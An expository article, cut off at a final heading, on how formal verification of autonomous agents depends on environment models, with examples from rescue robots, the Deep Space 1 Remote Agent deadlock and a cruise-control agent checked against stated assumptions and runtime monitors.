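# The environment-modeling problem in verifying autonomous agents

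## What a proof about an agent assumes

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof, usually with a computer's help, to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. It was developed for programs, chips and communication protocols, where an engineer can often list the possible inputs. An autonomous agent is a system that perceives its surroundings, decides and acts without step-by-step human instruction, such as a rescue robot, a driverless car or a program that books travel for its owner. Its actions depend on what it encounters, so a proof about it needs a description of its surroundings. The environment is everything outside the verified agent that can affect it or be affected by it, including physics, sensors, people and other software. The environment model is the formal description of the environment used in the proof. No such model is complete, and the environment-modeling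 problem is to work out what a proof establishes when its model leaves things out.

Dennis's *Verifying Autonomous Systems* describes a robot whose decision-making program has only two plans. The robot stops if it believes there is an obstacle, and follows a path if it believes there is one. Other software reduces the sensor data to two yes-or-no facts, "obstacle" and "path". Facts that reach an agent this way are called percepts. The specification, the formal statement of what the agent must or must not do, is that if the agent believes there is an obstacle, it will try to stop.

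Two yes-or-no percepts give four cases: neither, obstacle only, path only, and both. Both plans apply only in the last case, where the outcome depends on which plan the programmer ranked higher. If the ranking is wrong, the robot follows the path into the obstacle. Errors like this, where the programmer has not settled what should happen when several things occur at once, are typical of what Dennis and her collaborators find.

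The stopping rule is a safety property if we read it as forbidding the robot to keep driving while it believes there is an obstacle. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as "after every stop the robot eventually moves again". Logicians write these as □¬bad and ◇good, where □ means "at all future moments" and ◇ means "at some future moment".

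There are two main ways to establish such properties. Model checking automatically explores every reachable state of a model. Here a program would run the agent through the four cases. Ten decisions in a row allow 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of percepts. Many of these lead to the same state, which keeps the method practicable for small agents, but rapid growth in the number of states (state-space explosion) is a persistent weakness. Theorem proving derives the specification through machine-checked logical steps. For example, the stopping plan outranks the other and the agent believes there is an obstacle, so it stops. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) write that theorem proving gives stronger and more general results but takes time and requires highly skilled users.

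### The central form

Whichever method produces it, a proof about an agent in an environment has the form

S ∥ E ⊨ φ

A proof about an agent shows that the agent S, running in the environment model E, satisfies the specification φ. E represents a set of behaviours called the modelled envelope. Each behaviour is one sequence of events that the environment might produce.

The result carries over to the real world if E includes everything the real environment E* can do and the real agent behaves as S does. A real run consists of a sequence of events from E* and the agent's responses to them. That sequence also belongs to E, so the proof covered the run, and φ holds on it. In symbols, Beh(E*) ⊆ Beh(E) gives Beh(S ∥ E*) ⊆ Beh(S ∥ E), and every run in the larger set satisfies φ. The argument doesn't require knowing which events will occur, only that E omits none of them. Dennis and colleagues address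 the assumption about the agent by checking the program itself, on a modified Java virtual machine that steps through all its possible executions.

One missing behaviour is enough to break the argument. Suppose the person modelling the two-plan robot reasons that a blocked path is no path, and so strikes out the case with both percepts. The robot with the wrong ranking now passes: in the three remaining cases it stops whenever it believes there is an obstacle. Then a branch falls across a real path, the image software reports both facts, and the robot drives into the branch. Every step of the proof was valid. (Leaving out cases on purpose has good uses, and the cruise-control agent in a later section shows them.)

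An over-approximation is a model that includes all the real behaviours and some impossible ones. A property that holds on every run of the model also holds on every real run, so "always" claims carry over to the real system. Claims that something is possible may not carry over, because the run that supports them may be one of the impossible ones. In a model where percepts arrive at random, the robot can perceive "path" at every step for an hour, so a model checker will find a run on which it travels for an hour without stopping. If the real building has only ten metres of corridor, that run cannot happen.

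An under-approximation contains only behaviours that the real world can produce, though perhaps not all of them. A collection of recorded test drives is one example. A recording of the robot getting stuck proves that this can happen, but having no such recording doesn't prove that the robot never gets stuck.

Over-approximation can make even true "always" claims unprovable. One example is the claim "after every stop the robot eventually moves again". In the random model the obstacle percept may arrive forever, so the model checker returns that run as a counterexample, although in the actual corridor people step aside. Dennis and colleagues call such results false negatives. Their example is a model that replaces an agent's decision-making with a free choice among all outcomes, and so contains states that the real decision-maker would have ruled out. The error is on the safe side, but someone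 then has to decide, by more than logic, whether the counterexample is a danger or an artefact of a loose model.

### A proof against a model

The proof does not establish its premise that E contains everything the real world does. Smith (1985) built a general argument on this gap in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper written for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. The paper opens with an incident on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large contingent of Soviet missiles was heading for the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals, a possibility the designers had not predicted. The officers who met to assess the threat held off on retaliating, partly because Khrushchev was in New York.

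Smith places a model between the computer and the world. Program verification takes its techniques from a branch of logic that studies the relation between the computer and the model. He wrote that there was no theory of the relation between the model and the world. A proof of correctness therefore shows only that a program agrees with a specification written in terms of the same model. Smith wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". Simulation has the same limitation, because simulators are also built from models.

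Smith also gives a smaller example, in which the specification is at fault. It asks for a program that takes a number C and returns A and B such that A × B = C. A programmer can write one, prove it correct, and find that for 14 it returns 1 and 14, which is not what the specification's writer wanted. The 1960 moon failure was different because the system's model did not match the sky. Smith saw no reason to believe that a formal specification and a proof would have revealed that problem.

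A modeller could have included the moon without thinking of it, by allowing any radar echo whatever in the environment model E. But the claim "the system reports an attack only when there is one" cannot be proved in that model, because an echo pattern that looks like missiles can arrive when there are none. To get the proof, the modeller would have had to assume that only missiles produce such patterns, which was false. Someone who took the failed proof seriously might therefore have found the problem, which a model restrictive enough to allow the proof would have hidden.

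### Writing the assumption down

If the link between model and world cannot be proved, it can at least be put on paper where people can check it. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work this out for ordinary control software. They separate three kinds of statement. The requirement R describes what the customer wants to be true in the environment. The specification S describes what the machine does at its interface with the environment. The environment properties, or domain knowledge, are facts that hold whatever the machine does. They use the letter E for these; later writers often use W, which avoids a clash here. The job is done when

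W, S ⊢ R

that is, when the requirement follows by proof from the domain knowledge and the specification together.

Their example is a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying, so the number of entries must never exceed the number of coins. The controlling computer gets no signal when somebody enters, and it cannot make anybody insert a coin. It can only lock and unlock the barrier. Two facts about the turnstile bridge the gap. Pushes and entries alternate: a visitor must push the barrier to a halfway position before entering, and the next visitor cannot push until the previous one is in. And nobody can push a locked barrier. It follows that a computer which keeps pushes from outnumbering coins also keeps entries from outnumbering coins:

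entries ≤ pushes ≤ coins

Hydraulic damping guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least 10 more before the next push, so the computer has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier once the credit is used up.

An observer at the turnstile could refute any of these facts. Jackson and Zave point out, for example, that two pushes in a row would falsify the alternation. They do not know what the mechanism does if it receives two lock signals in a row (it might jam, or ignore the second), so their specification requires the computer never to send them. This keeps the machine within the part of the world they have described.

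The listed assumptions don't cover a visitor who climbs over the barrier. The model defines an entry as a visitor pushing the barrier all the way, so climbing over doesn't count as one. The formal requirement therefore still holds, even though the visitor got in without paying. It is much easier to check a written assumption than to notice an event that the model leaves out.

The same analysis applies to at least one real accident. O'Reilly's *11.2 Reliability requirements*, a section of the textbook *Software Engineering*, describes an aircraft that landed in Warsaw during a thunderstorm in September 1993. For nine seconds after touchdown, the computer-controlled brakes did not work because the system still registered the aircraft as airborne. A safety feature also blocked reverse thrust, because using it in flight would be catastrophic. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and caught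 fire. The inquiry found that the braking software had operated according to its specification. In the terms of the zoo turnstile, S held and R failed, so W was wrong. At some point the designers had assumed that the sensor readings would show whether the aircraft was on the ground, and on that runway they did not.

### A robot that looks for survivors

Dennis and colleagues apply the same separation to an agent. Their robot searches for a person buried in a collapsed building, which they model as a three-by-three grid. The person is in one of the squares, and the robot can detect them only from that square. The robot's program has explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Its goal is to be able to leave, which it achieves when it believes either that it has found the person or that the area is empty. Until then, it keeps picking an unchecked square, going there and looking.

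The environment model could hardly be smaller. Each time the program asks for percepts, the model either supplies "human here" or does not, at random, and the model checker follows both branches. The model contains no rubble and no positions. Strictly speaking it contains no person either. Against it the model checker proves two properties:

- Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes that it has found the human or believes that the area is empty.
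- If the robot never believes it sees the human, then for each of the nine squares it will at some point believe that it is there.

The robot provably either believes at some point that it sees the person or, for every square, believes at some point that it is there. To conclude that the robot rescues the person, Dennis and colleagues add three assumptions about the world. First, the sensors are accurate, meaning the robot believes it sees the person if and only if the two share a square. Second, the motors are accurate, meaning the robot believes it is in a square if and only if it is. Third, the person does not move.

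The proof that the robot finds the human is then short. If the robot ever believes it sees the human, its accurate sensors mean that the two share a square, and the search is over. Suppose instead that it never believes this. Then it will believe itself to be in each square in turn, and because its motors are accurate, it really will be in each. The human does not move, so the robot will at some point share the human's square, and its accurate sensors will make it believe it sees the human, which contradicts the supposition. An automatic prover confirmed the theorem for the nine-square grid.

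The theorem depends on every one of the assumptions. For example, a person who crawls into a square that the robot has just checked may never share a square with it. The robot then completes its tour, believes the area is empty and leaves, while both properties that the model checker proved remain true. The same can happen when deep rubble prevents the sensors from detecting a person.

The assumption about the motors matters more than it seems to. In the published program, the plan that moves the robot first records the new square as its current position and only then issues the command to move. The robot's belief about its position therefore doesn't depend on whether it actually moved, and a robot whose wheels spin on gravel could record all nine squares as visited without leaving the first. The program itself contains a fourth assumption. The robot concludes that the area is empty when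 it believes every square on its list is empty, so a cellar that is not on the list never counts as unsearched. This is a closed-world assumption, the rule that whatever is not stated or derivable is false.

### From the world to the agent's beliefs

The model checker proved properties only of the rescue robot's beliefs, an approach Dennis and colleagues recommend as a general method. They replace the safety property □¬bad with □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes that", and ◇good with ◇B good. They paraphrase the safety version as the agent never believing that something bad happens, which is weaker than the formula. An agent with no belief about the danger either way satisfies the paraphrase but not the formula, which requires the agent to always believe that nothing bad happens.

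The retreat expands E to every possible sequence of the percepts that the program can receive, and restricts φ to what the agent believes, intends and does. No real environment can fall outside this E, because whatever happens in the world either reaches the agent as some combination of those percepts or does not reach it. The premise for which Smith could find no theory becomes trivially true, so the proof requires no model of the world.

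Attempting these proofs can uncover faults. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, describe a satellite agent that has to hold a set path. They tried to verify that, under suitable conditions, it would always return to that path. The attempt failed and revealed several bugs. In one, a request to change position arrived during a repair, and the satellite tried to move to two places at once.

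Fisher, Dennis and Webster also defend the method on principle. They want to judge an agent as people judge a human operator, by whether it took the available information into account and competently made the safest choice. A proof about beliefs distinguishes an agent that causes harm because of mistaken beliefs about its surroundings from one that causes harm knowingly. If the robot moves on and leaves behind a survivor its sensors could not reach, they do not count the system as incorrect, because it made the best decision it could with the information it had.

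A proof about an agent's beliefs and choices is reasonably sufficient for questions of blame, and perhaps for some questions of certification. People whose safety depends on the agent also need its beliefs to be accurate. One property verified for an unmanned aircraft, taken from the rules of the air, is that if the agent believes an object is approaching head-on, it believes that the aircraft's direction is to the right. If the detector fails, the agent never believes that anything is approaching, so it satisfies the property even if the aircraft collides with something. Smith warned of a similar problem in 1985. He wrote that designers who cannot specify the people around a system come under pressure to specify the system entirely by its internal actions, and end up proving that it will raise a certain line by three volts when what matters is whether the attack is real.

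Even a claim about what an agent will come to believe can be impossible to prove. Dennis and colleagues give the rescue robot a partner that lifts rubble until its sensors report that the person is clear. They cannot prove that this partner will ever believe the person is free, because in the random environment that report may never come. They can prove that if the lifter believes there is a person at some position, it will eventually either intend to free that person or believe it has done so.

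Fisher, Dennis and Webster's method verifies whether an agent chooses correctly given what it believes. They explicitly leave the accuracy and reliability of those beliefs to other techniques. For a robot in rubble or an aircraft in cloud, most of the danger may well come from wrong or unreliable beliefs.

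## Deep Space 1: a spacecraft agent checked only in part

Deep Space 1 was a probe that NASA launched in October 1998 to test new technology. For parts of one week in May 1999, a program called the Remote Agent controlled it, the first time artificial-intelligence software had operated a spacecraft. Two years earlier, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center had model-checked part of the program and found errors in it. In flight, the agent locked up within a day because of an error in a part that nobody had model-checked. The lockup occurred when events inside the agent's own computer happened in an order that no ground test had produced, and it had little to do with conditions in space.

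Operators gave the Remote Agent goals instead of timed lists of commands. According to the team's final report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000), the flight's mission profile contained only two goals: an hour of navigation work every day, and at most twelve hours of thrust from the ion engine. A planner used a model of the spacecraft to turn such goals into a schedule of tasks. A diagnosis program called Livingstone compared the commands sent with the sensor readings, inferred which components were working, and suggested repairs. The Executive carried out the plan. It broke each task into commands, ran many tasks at once, and requested a repair from Livingstone or a new plan from the planner when something went wrong.

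Tasks that run at the same time can conflict, as when one needs the camera on and another tries to switch it off. The Executive therefore required a task to lock a condition such as "camera on" in a table before bringing it about. A separate database recorded which conditions held on board. If a switch failed and the camera went off, the table and the database would no longer match. A background task, the daemon, had to detect the mismatch and interrupt every task that relied on the camera.

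### The 1997 model

In April and May 1997 the Ames group checked this machinery with SPIN, a model checker that reads models written in its own language, so the group had to rewrite the Executive's LISP code. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that about 3,000 lines of LISP became a 500-line model. The model kept the operations on the lock table, dropped most other details, and included only a few tasks and conditions. Building it took about 12 person-weeks. Checking it took about one week, and a typical run lasted between half a second and 20 seconds.

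They checked two properties. The first was that a task releases all its locks before it ends. The second was that if a locked condition fails, the tasks that depend on it will hear of it:

□(condition broken → ◇ dependent tasks informed)

The attempt turned up five errors. One broke the first property, three broke the second, and the fifth only made some code run twice. The error in releasing locks occurred because the programmers had protected a task against interruption everywhere except during the release, so a task interrupted at that moment ended with its lock still in place. According to the programming team, testing would probably have missed these errors, and one of them exposed a major design flaw.

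### The lost signal

One of the three errors in the second property matters most here, because a nearly identical error later stopped the spacecraft's agent. The daemon ran in a loop, comparing the lock table with the database and repairing any mismatch. Every change to either record sent out a signal and added one to a counter. After each comparison and any repairs, the daemon added up the counters to see whether anything had happened while it was busy. If the total had changed, it repeated the loop; otherwise, it slept until the next signal.

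Suppose the remembered total is 11. The failure goes like this:

1. The daemon finds the table and the database consistent.
2. It adds up the counters, gets 11, and takes the branch that leads to sleep.
3. Before it is asleep, the scheduler (the software that chooses which task runs next) switches to something else. The camera fails. The database changes, the total rises to 12, and a signal goes out. A signal wakes only tasks that are already asleep, so this one has no effect on the daemon.
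4. The daemon resumes where it left off and goes to sleep without looking at the counters again.

The tasks that need the camera now carry on without it, and the daemon sleeps until some later change wakes it. The programmers had added the counters to keep the daemon from missing a change, but they only help if nothing can happen between reading them and going to sleep. Havelund and colleagues suggested putting the test and the wait inside a critical section, a stretch of code during which the scheduler cannot switch tasks.

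### Twenty hours in flight

On Monday 17 May 1999, at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time, a message from the probe confirmed that the Remote Agent had taken over. At about seven the next morning, the ground team saw that the Remote Agent had not switched off the ion engine as it should have. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues write in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the spacecraft was healthy and in no apparent danger, but the plan seemed to have stopped executing. The team queried the Executive through its low-level commands and then ended the run, with about 70 percent of the experiment's objectives met.

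By late Tuesday afternoon they had found a test and a wait with no critical section around them. This time two tasks depended on each other. The first waited for event 1 and then signalled event 2, while the second waited for event 2 and then signalled event 1. If event 1 arrived between the first task's test and its wait, the first task missed it and went to sleep. The second task then waited for event 2, which only the first could signal, so the two were deadlocked. The 1997 daemon could have woken at the next change on board, but nothing was left to wake either of these tasks.

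More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not shown the error, and the same race between the two tasks had occurred thousands of times on the ground without a deadlock. The team wrote a patch overnight, but the project decided not to send it because it had not been tested enough and because ground experience suggested that the deadlock was very unlikely to recur in the six-hour run planned for Friday. The second reason was weak, since the same ground experience had suggested that Monday's run was safe. But the team had prepared a procedure in case the deadlock returned, and a single command could switch the agent off. Friday's run completed the remaining objectives. *Very Remote Debugging*, a popular retelling, says the team fixed the running code, but the team's own reports contradict this.

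### A weekend with the source code

Meanwhile the team had given the Ames group the Executive's code and challenged them to find the error without being told where it was. The group ran this as what they called a clean-room experiment, with a deadline of Monday. On Friday afternoon some members read the code and picked out roughly 700 suspicious lines, which they gave to the others on Saturday without saying what they suspected. By Sunday morning these members had a small model in Java, which the group's own translator, Java PathFinder, turned into input for SPIN. SPIN found the same deadlock that had occurred in flight.

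The group succeeded quickly, but it already had clues. They had heard that the failure involved a "handshake" between a planning process and an Executive process, and members of both teams recognised the pattern from 1997, which greatly narrowed the search. Pecheur says in *Verification and Validation of Autonomy Software at NASA* that understanding the LISP was the hardest part, and that writing the two-page Java model then took three hours. The model checker's contribution was to demonstrate the error the group already suspected.

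### The scheduler as part of the environment

The deadlock required only that the scheduler run the two tasks in an unlucky order, and nothing outside the spacecraft had to go wrong. A proof about one piece of a program has to treat everything around that piece as environment, including the scheduler and the rest of the agent's own code. Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, writes that the simulated environment must provide every stimulus the program may encounter in operation.

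SPIN did this well for scheduling. It tried every order in which the modelled tasks could take their steps, including orders that engineers would have considered very unlikely. A test run covers only one order, which the tester doesn't choose. Pecheur points out that passing a test doesn't guarantee that this kind of software will behave correctly even in the scenario tested, because the same inputs can lead to a different sequence of steps the next time.

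The scheduler in flight also differed slightly from the one the programmers had started with. LISP's thread scheduler originally relied on a frequent wake-up call, which went against the design of the probe's flight software. Nayak and colleagues report that they had to change how the scheduler switched between tasks so that it could use a less frequent call. That change need not have caused the deadlock, but it shows how much the timing of tasks could depend on the machine and on whatever else was running there. Thousands of safe races on the ground are therefore good evidence about ground conditions, but weaker evidence about a computer with a different load.

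During Friday's run, a message about the state of the ion engine was lost on its way to the Remote Agent, so the agent's estimate of that state became wrong. The error did no harm. The team knew that the agent was vulnerable to lost messages, but had judged the solution, repeating each value periodically, to be outside the scope of an experiment. A proof that assumed every message arrives would not have covered this run, however carefully it modeled the scheduler.

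### Counting to three

The group modeled the program much less carefully than the scheduler. In 1997 they removed detail by judgement, without proving that errors in the LISP code would still appear in the model, and they acknowledge that they may have lost some errors this way. Finding no errors would therefore have been little evidence that the program was correct, which is why Pecheur describes model checking as a way to prove systems wrong rather than right. The limit on the number of tasks raises the same doubt, since a property that holds for four components may fail for five.

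The Java model of the flight error uses this kind of shortcut for its event counters. In the real program the counters grow without limit, which would give the model checker infinitely many states, so the group made them run 0, 1, 2 and then back to 0. A task only checks whether the counter has changed since it last looked, and this check is still correct after one or two signals. After three signals the counter is back at its old value, so the task in the model goes to sleep, while the task in the real program would detect the change and carry on. In that case the model includes a run that cannot happen and omits the one that does, so it is neither an over-approximation nor an under-approximation.

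The shortcut is harmless if the other task never sends three signals between two checks. The group hadn't proved this assumption about neighbouring code, though it seems plausible for two tasks that take turns. The missing proof hardly mattered for their purpose, because they were looking for an error and could compare the one they found with the real one.

Havelund and colleagues then describe a tool that avoids the guess by using predicate abstraction. It removes the counters and keeps only yes-or-no facts about them, such as "the task's remembered count equals the event's count". For each statement in the program, an automatic logic checker works out how these facts change. If the two counts are equal and the event's count goes up by one, they become unequal. If they were unequal before the increase, they might become equal or stay unequal. Unless another recorded fact settles the question,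 the abstract program allows both outcomes and the model checker follows each.

Because the abstract program allows both answers wherever information is missing, no real run can drop out. The abstract program is therefore an over-approximation, also called a sound abstraction, and a proof that it never deadlocks carries over to the Java program. The user has to choose which facts to keep, and a poor choice gives a model too loose to prove anything. The guarantee covers only the step from Java to the abstract program, and a person had still translated the LISP into Java by hand. (Robots that move through continuous space need another kind of abstraction, which the section on the ground robot takes up.)

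The technique also made it practical to check larger models. A set of slides, *JAVA Model Checking*, describes another way of finding the same deadlock. A fuller Java translation of the faulty code had about 10⁶⁰ states, far too many to explore. An automatic analysis of a single run showed that tasks were using the event counter without protection. After predicate abstraction, the model checker found the deadlock within 15 seconds.

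### Would a wider check have caught it?

Bernard and colleagues wrote that the deadlock gave "strong impetus" to research on formal verification. They recommended formal methods for the reasoning engines at the core of such agents, which stay the same from one mission to the next, so several missions could share the cost. Havelund and colleagues wondered why nobody had extended the 1997 check to the rest of the Executive, since doing so might have exposed the error before launch.

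They give two reasons. First, the purpose in 1997 was to evaluate the technology, not to validate the Remote Agent, and the group lacked the resources for a full check. Second, the faulty code was written after the 1997 check had ended.

The second reason weakens the lesson more. If the group had checked every line of the Executive that existed in May 1997, they would still have missed this error. To catch it, they would have had to keep checking as the code changed, and checking was slow. Lowry puts the rate in 1997 at about 30 lines per person per day, and the size of the subsystem that deadlocked at 10,000 lines of LISP. At that rate, one person would have needed more than 300 working days for a single pass. By 2002 the rate had risen to 1,000 lines a day, which would have cut the time to about ten days. The lesson was therefore more reasonable for later missions than for this one.

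From January 1999, a board reviewed each proposed change to the Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66, largely because the team no longer had the resources to repeat even ordinary tests of the whole system after every change.

In 1997 the group had reported the pattern, a test followed by an unprotected wait, and suggested a fix. Searching new code for that pattern would probably have found the second case, perhaps with less effort, and the group used a similar method to find it over the weekend.

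Ron Garret, who designed the language that the Executive's programmers used to write tasks, remembers the preparation differently. In CoRecursive's *LISP in Space*, a podcast interview, he says the team was very confident because it had a formal proof that the language preserved its safety guarantees and had done extensive ground testing. If he means the 1997 work, that was a check of a hand-made model of some of the core services, and it found five errors. The programmers could fix those errors, but the check did not cover code they had yet to write.

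## A cruise-control agent: three ways to model what it perceives

The Ames group had to rewrite the Remote Agent's code before they could check it, but Dennis, Fisher and their collaborators run the agent's own program inside the model checker. The program still needs inputs from the outside world. The checker has to go back and try other branches, and a real motorway can't be returned to an earlier state, so the modeller writes a stand-in for the world. The stand-in can supply every possible input, a random selection, or every input except those the modeller assumes will not occur, and what "verified" means depends on which of these it supplies.

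Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018) compared the first and last of these on a cruise-control agent in a three-page abstract, *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*. They developed the example in *Verifying and Validating Autonomous Systems* (2018) and *Towards a Holistic Approach to Verification and Validation of Autonomous Cognitive Systems* (2021).

The agent receives four percepts: it is safe to accelerate, the car is at the speed limit, the driver is braking, and the driver is accelerating. Its program has ten plans and starts with the goal of being at the speed limit. The agent accelerates if it believes that this is safe and that the driver is pressing neither pedal. When "safe" disappears, it brakes. If the driver accelerates, the agent goes along with it only when it believes that this is safe. (Its program also makes the closed-world assumption,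 which the section on game-playing agents takes up.)

In a car or a simulator, separate software called an abstraction engine turns speeds and distances into the four percepts. In the checker, a short Java class replaces the road, the sensors and the abstraction engine. Whenever the agent acts or goes to sleep, the class clears the old percepts and supplies a new set. The checker is Agent Java PathFinder, an extension of a NASA tool for checking Java programs. It is still in use. *A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (2022) applies it to the decision-making part of a robot, and *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the tool because it checks the code that will run, without slowing the agent down.

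### Every combination

Four yes-or-no percepts have 2⁴ = 16 subsets. In the simplest model of the environment, any subset can follow any other, and the checker tries all 16 at every query. Ferrando and colleagues call this an unstructured abstraction because it assumes nothing about how the environment behaves.

The property they checked was

□(B safe → □◇(B safe ∨ B braking))

where B again means "the car believes". Once the car has believed that it is safe, it will always, sooner or later, believe again either that it is safe or that it is braking. So it cannot get stuck in a situation that it no longer believes to be safe without ever braking. The opening condition is there because the agent brakes of its own accord only when "safe" disappears, and a car that had never believed itself safe would have nothing to lose. In the 2021 version the check covered 7,378 states and took 12 minutes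 and 7 seconds.

"Verified" here means that the property holds for every sequence of the four percepts, however unrealistic. This includes sequences in which the driver presses both pedals at once or the car reaches and loses the speed limit at every step. As with the rescue robot, the result concerns only the agent's beliefs.

Verification time grows quickly, because every extra percept doubles the number of subsets. Twelve minutes is bearable for ten plans and four percepts, but the method would probably be too slow for a real car. The absurd sequences can also produce false negatives, as the endless obstacle did in the two-plan robot's corridor.

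### A random selection

In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, Webster, Cameron and colleagues checked an agent that flies a simulated unmanned aircraft. They used the same line of Java for exhaustive and random modeling of one value in the environment, the range of a sensor. The line sets this value to a whole number between two limits. When the program runs inside the model checker, the checker tries every number in the interval. Outside the checker, the line returns one pseudorandom number, and the program becomes an ordinary simulation.

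For a sampled environment, "verified" means that none of the sampled runs failed. The rarer a failure is, the weaker this evidence becomes. Suppose an agent fails only if one particular combination of four percepts arrives three times in a row, and a simulator picks each of the sixteen combinations with equal probability. A run of three queries then has a 1 in 4,096 chance of triggering the failure. A thousand such runs would miss it with a probability of about 78 percent, whereas an exhaustive check is certain to find it. But sampling never runs out of memory, and it works with a detailed simulator that no model checker could explore.

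The unmanned aircraft provided a real example. Its agent received a fuel update at three points in the mission but deleted the old belief at only two of them. It could therefore hold two different fuel levels at once, and might have approved a route for which it had too little fuel. Webster and colleagues had flown the agent in a flight simulator without noticing the error, because the virtual aircraft always had plenty of fuel. They had chosen those flights by hand, but a random selection could also have missed it. The model checker found the undeleted belief in less than six minutes. After a small correction, the full check took almost two hours and passed.

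### Leaving combinations out

The third kind of stand-in is a structured abstraction, which rules out some percepts by assumption. If the modeller assumes that no driver presses both pedals at once, the Java class never supplies a subset containing both "driver brakes" and "driver accelerates". The checker has less to explore, and it misses no real situation as long as the assumption is true.

For the 2021 version Ferrando and colleagues designed a small language for such assumptions, the Environment Assumptions for Autonomous Systems Language, or EAASL. They had previously written them in a logical notation that readers outside formal verification found too hard. Their difficulty is a common one: *Ensuring trustworthy and ethical behaviour in intelligent logical agents* (2024) quotes a remark that writing down the requirements is the biggest obstacle to checking systems while they run. An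 EAASL file names the agent, lists the beliefs it can get from the environment and the actions it can perform, and then states constraints of three kinds:

- A "when" constraint allows one fact to hold only while another does. For the car: when it believes that the driver accelerates, it believes that it is safe.
- A "before" constraint fixes an order. The car must believe that the driver accelerates before it first believes that it is at the speed limit. The earlier fact need not still hold when the later one arrives.
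- A "cause" constraint ties a percept to an action. If a rover commands its mast to open, the next thing it perceives about the mast is that it is open.

The "when" constraint removes four of the car's sixteen subsets, those with "driver accelerates" but without "safe". The "before" constraint then rules out half of the remaining twelve until the driver has accelerated for the first time. The 2018 versions used the same "when" assumption but paired it with the rule about the two pedals.

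| Version | Assumptions | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, 2018 abstract | accelerates only when safe; never both pedals | 949 states, 18:55 min | 355 states, 4:45 min |
| Car, 2018 full paper | the same two | 4,906 states, 32:17 min | 1,677 states, 8:22 min |
| Car, 2021 | accelerates only when safe; driver accelerates before the limit | 7,378 states, 12:07 min | 2,947 states, 4:33 min |
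| Mars rover, 2021 | nine constraints | out of memory | 10,438 states, 51 s |

In each version of the car, the assumptions cut the number of states to between 34 and 40 percent of the unstructured count. The absolute figures are harder to interpret. The unstructured count rose almost eightfold from the first version to the last, although both had the same four percepts, and the rover's check covered more than three times as many states as the car's in a fifth of the time.

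The rover is a simulation of NASA's Curiosity. Its agent patrols four waypoints, opening and closing a mast and an arm on the way. The property was that whenever the rover believes it is patrolling the first waypoint with its mast open and its arm closed, it will eventually believe it is patrolling the second with the mast closed and the arm open. The rover has eight percepts and so 256 subsets, and the unstructured check exhausted the memory of a machine with 16 gigabytes. The nine constraints say that:

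- the wheels, mast and arm must each report that they are ready before any movement can finish (three constraints);
- neither the mast nor the arm is ever open and closed at once (two);
- each command to open or close one of them succeeds (four).

None of the nine specifies that a movement ever finishes, but the rover moves on to the second waypoint only after it has perceived two completed movements. The proof must therefore rely on another part of the set-up to establish that movements finish.

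With a structured model, "verified" means that the property holds in every sequence the assumptions allow. The cruise-control agent had already passed the unstructured check, so the assumptions saved seven and a half minutes but weakened the result. That trade was not worthwhile for the car alone, though it was reasonable for Ferrando and colleagues to use the car to measure the saving. For the rover, no stronger result was available.

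Assumptions like these are easy to get wrong, because a wrong one can look plausible even in a file of sixteen lines. The reason given for the car's "before" constraint is that a car has to accelerate to reach the speed limit. But the constraint is about the driver, and this agent accelerates by itself when the driver is doing nothing. The model therefore leaves out every journey on which the agent brings the car up to the limit before the driver touches the accelerator. EAASL could have expressed the intended rule, since it also allows "the car performs accelerate before believing that it is at the speed limit". The mistake does not affect the proof about this agent, which holds without any assumptions.

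### One expression for the checker and the monitor

Ferrando and colleagues do not expect every assumption to be right, so they use the same description of the environment to generate both the Java class for the checker and a runtime monitor. The monitor is a program that checks, while the agent runs, whether the observed events fit the model.

The shared description is a trace expression, a formula that stands for a set of event sequences. An event is a percept appearing, a percept disappearing, or the agent performing an action. Two expressions can be combined so that one follows the other, either one applies, their events interleave in any order, or both apply at once. The compiler first interleaves all the events freely, which gives the unstructured model. For each constraint, it then adds an expression that every sequence must also satisfy, filtered to the events that the constraint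 is about.

The constraint that the driver accelerates only when it is safe becomes a small machine with three states:

1. Neither fact holds. "Safe" may appear, which leads to state 2. "Driver accelerates" may not appear.
2. Only "safe" holds. It may disappear, which leads back to state 1, or "driver accelerates" may appear, which leads to state 3.
3. Both hold. "Driver accelerates" may disappear, which leads back to state 2. "Safe" may not disappear.

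The third state makes the assumption much stronger than its English wording, which seems to be about careful drivers. The assumption also implies that no hazard ever arises while the driver's foot is on the accelerator. If a lorry pulls out in front of an accelerating car, "safe" stops being true and the assumption is false, although the driver has done nothing wrong.

To build the checker's model, the compiler lists the subsets that satisfy the "when" constraints. The Java class picks a subset by number, and the checker tries every number. For a "before" constraint, the class also records whether the first fact has appeared, and for a "cause" constraint, it reads the agent's last action. The monitor, written in the logic-programming language Prolog, follows the trace expression directly. As each event happens, the monitor moves to the next state if the expression allows the event and reports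 an error if it does not.

The Java class and the monitor do not behave in quite the same way. The class replaces one whole subset with another, so "safe" and "driver accelerates" can vanish together in a single step. At run time the monitor receives that change as two events, and it reports a violation if "safe" disappears first. Here the monitor is stricter than the model in the proof, so the worst result is a false alarm. If the monitor were more lenient than the model, it would accept a run that the proof had not covered. Ferrando and colleagues have not proved that the generated model matches its trace expression, and they list this as future work. Their evidence for a match is that, with no constraints, the generated model gave the same 7,378 states as one written by hand.

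### A proof that passed and a car that crashed

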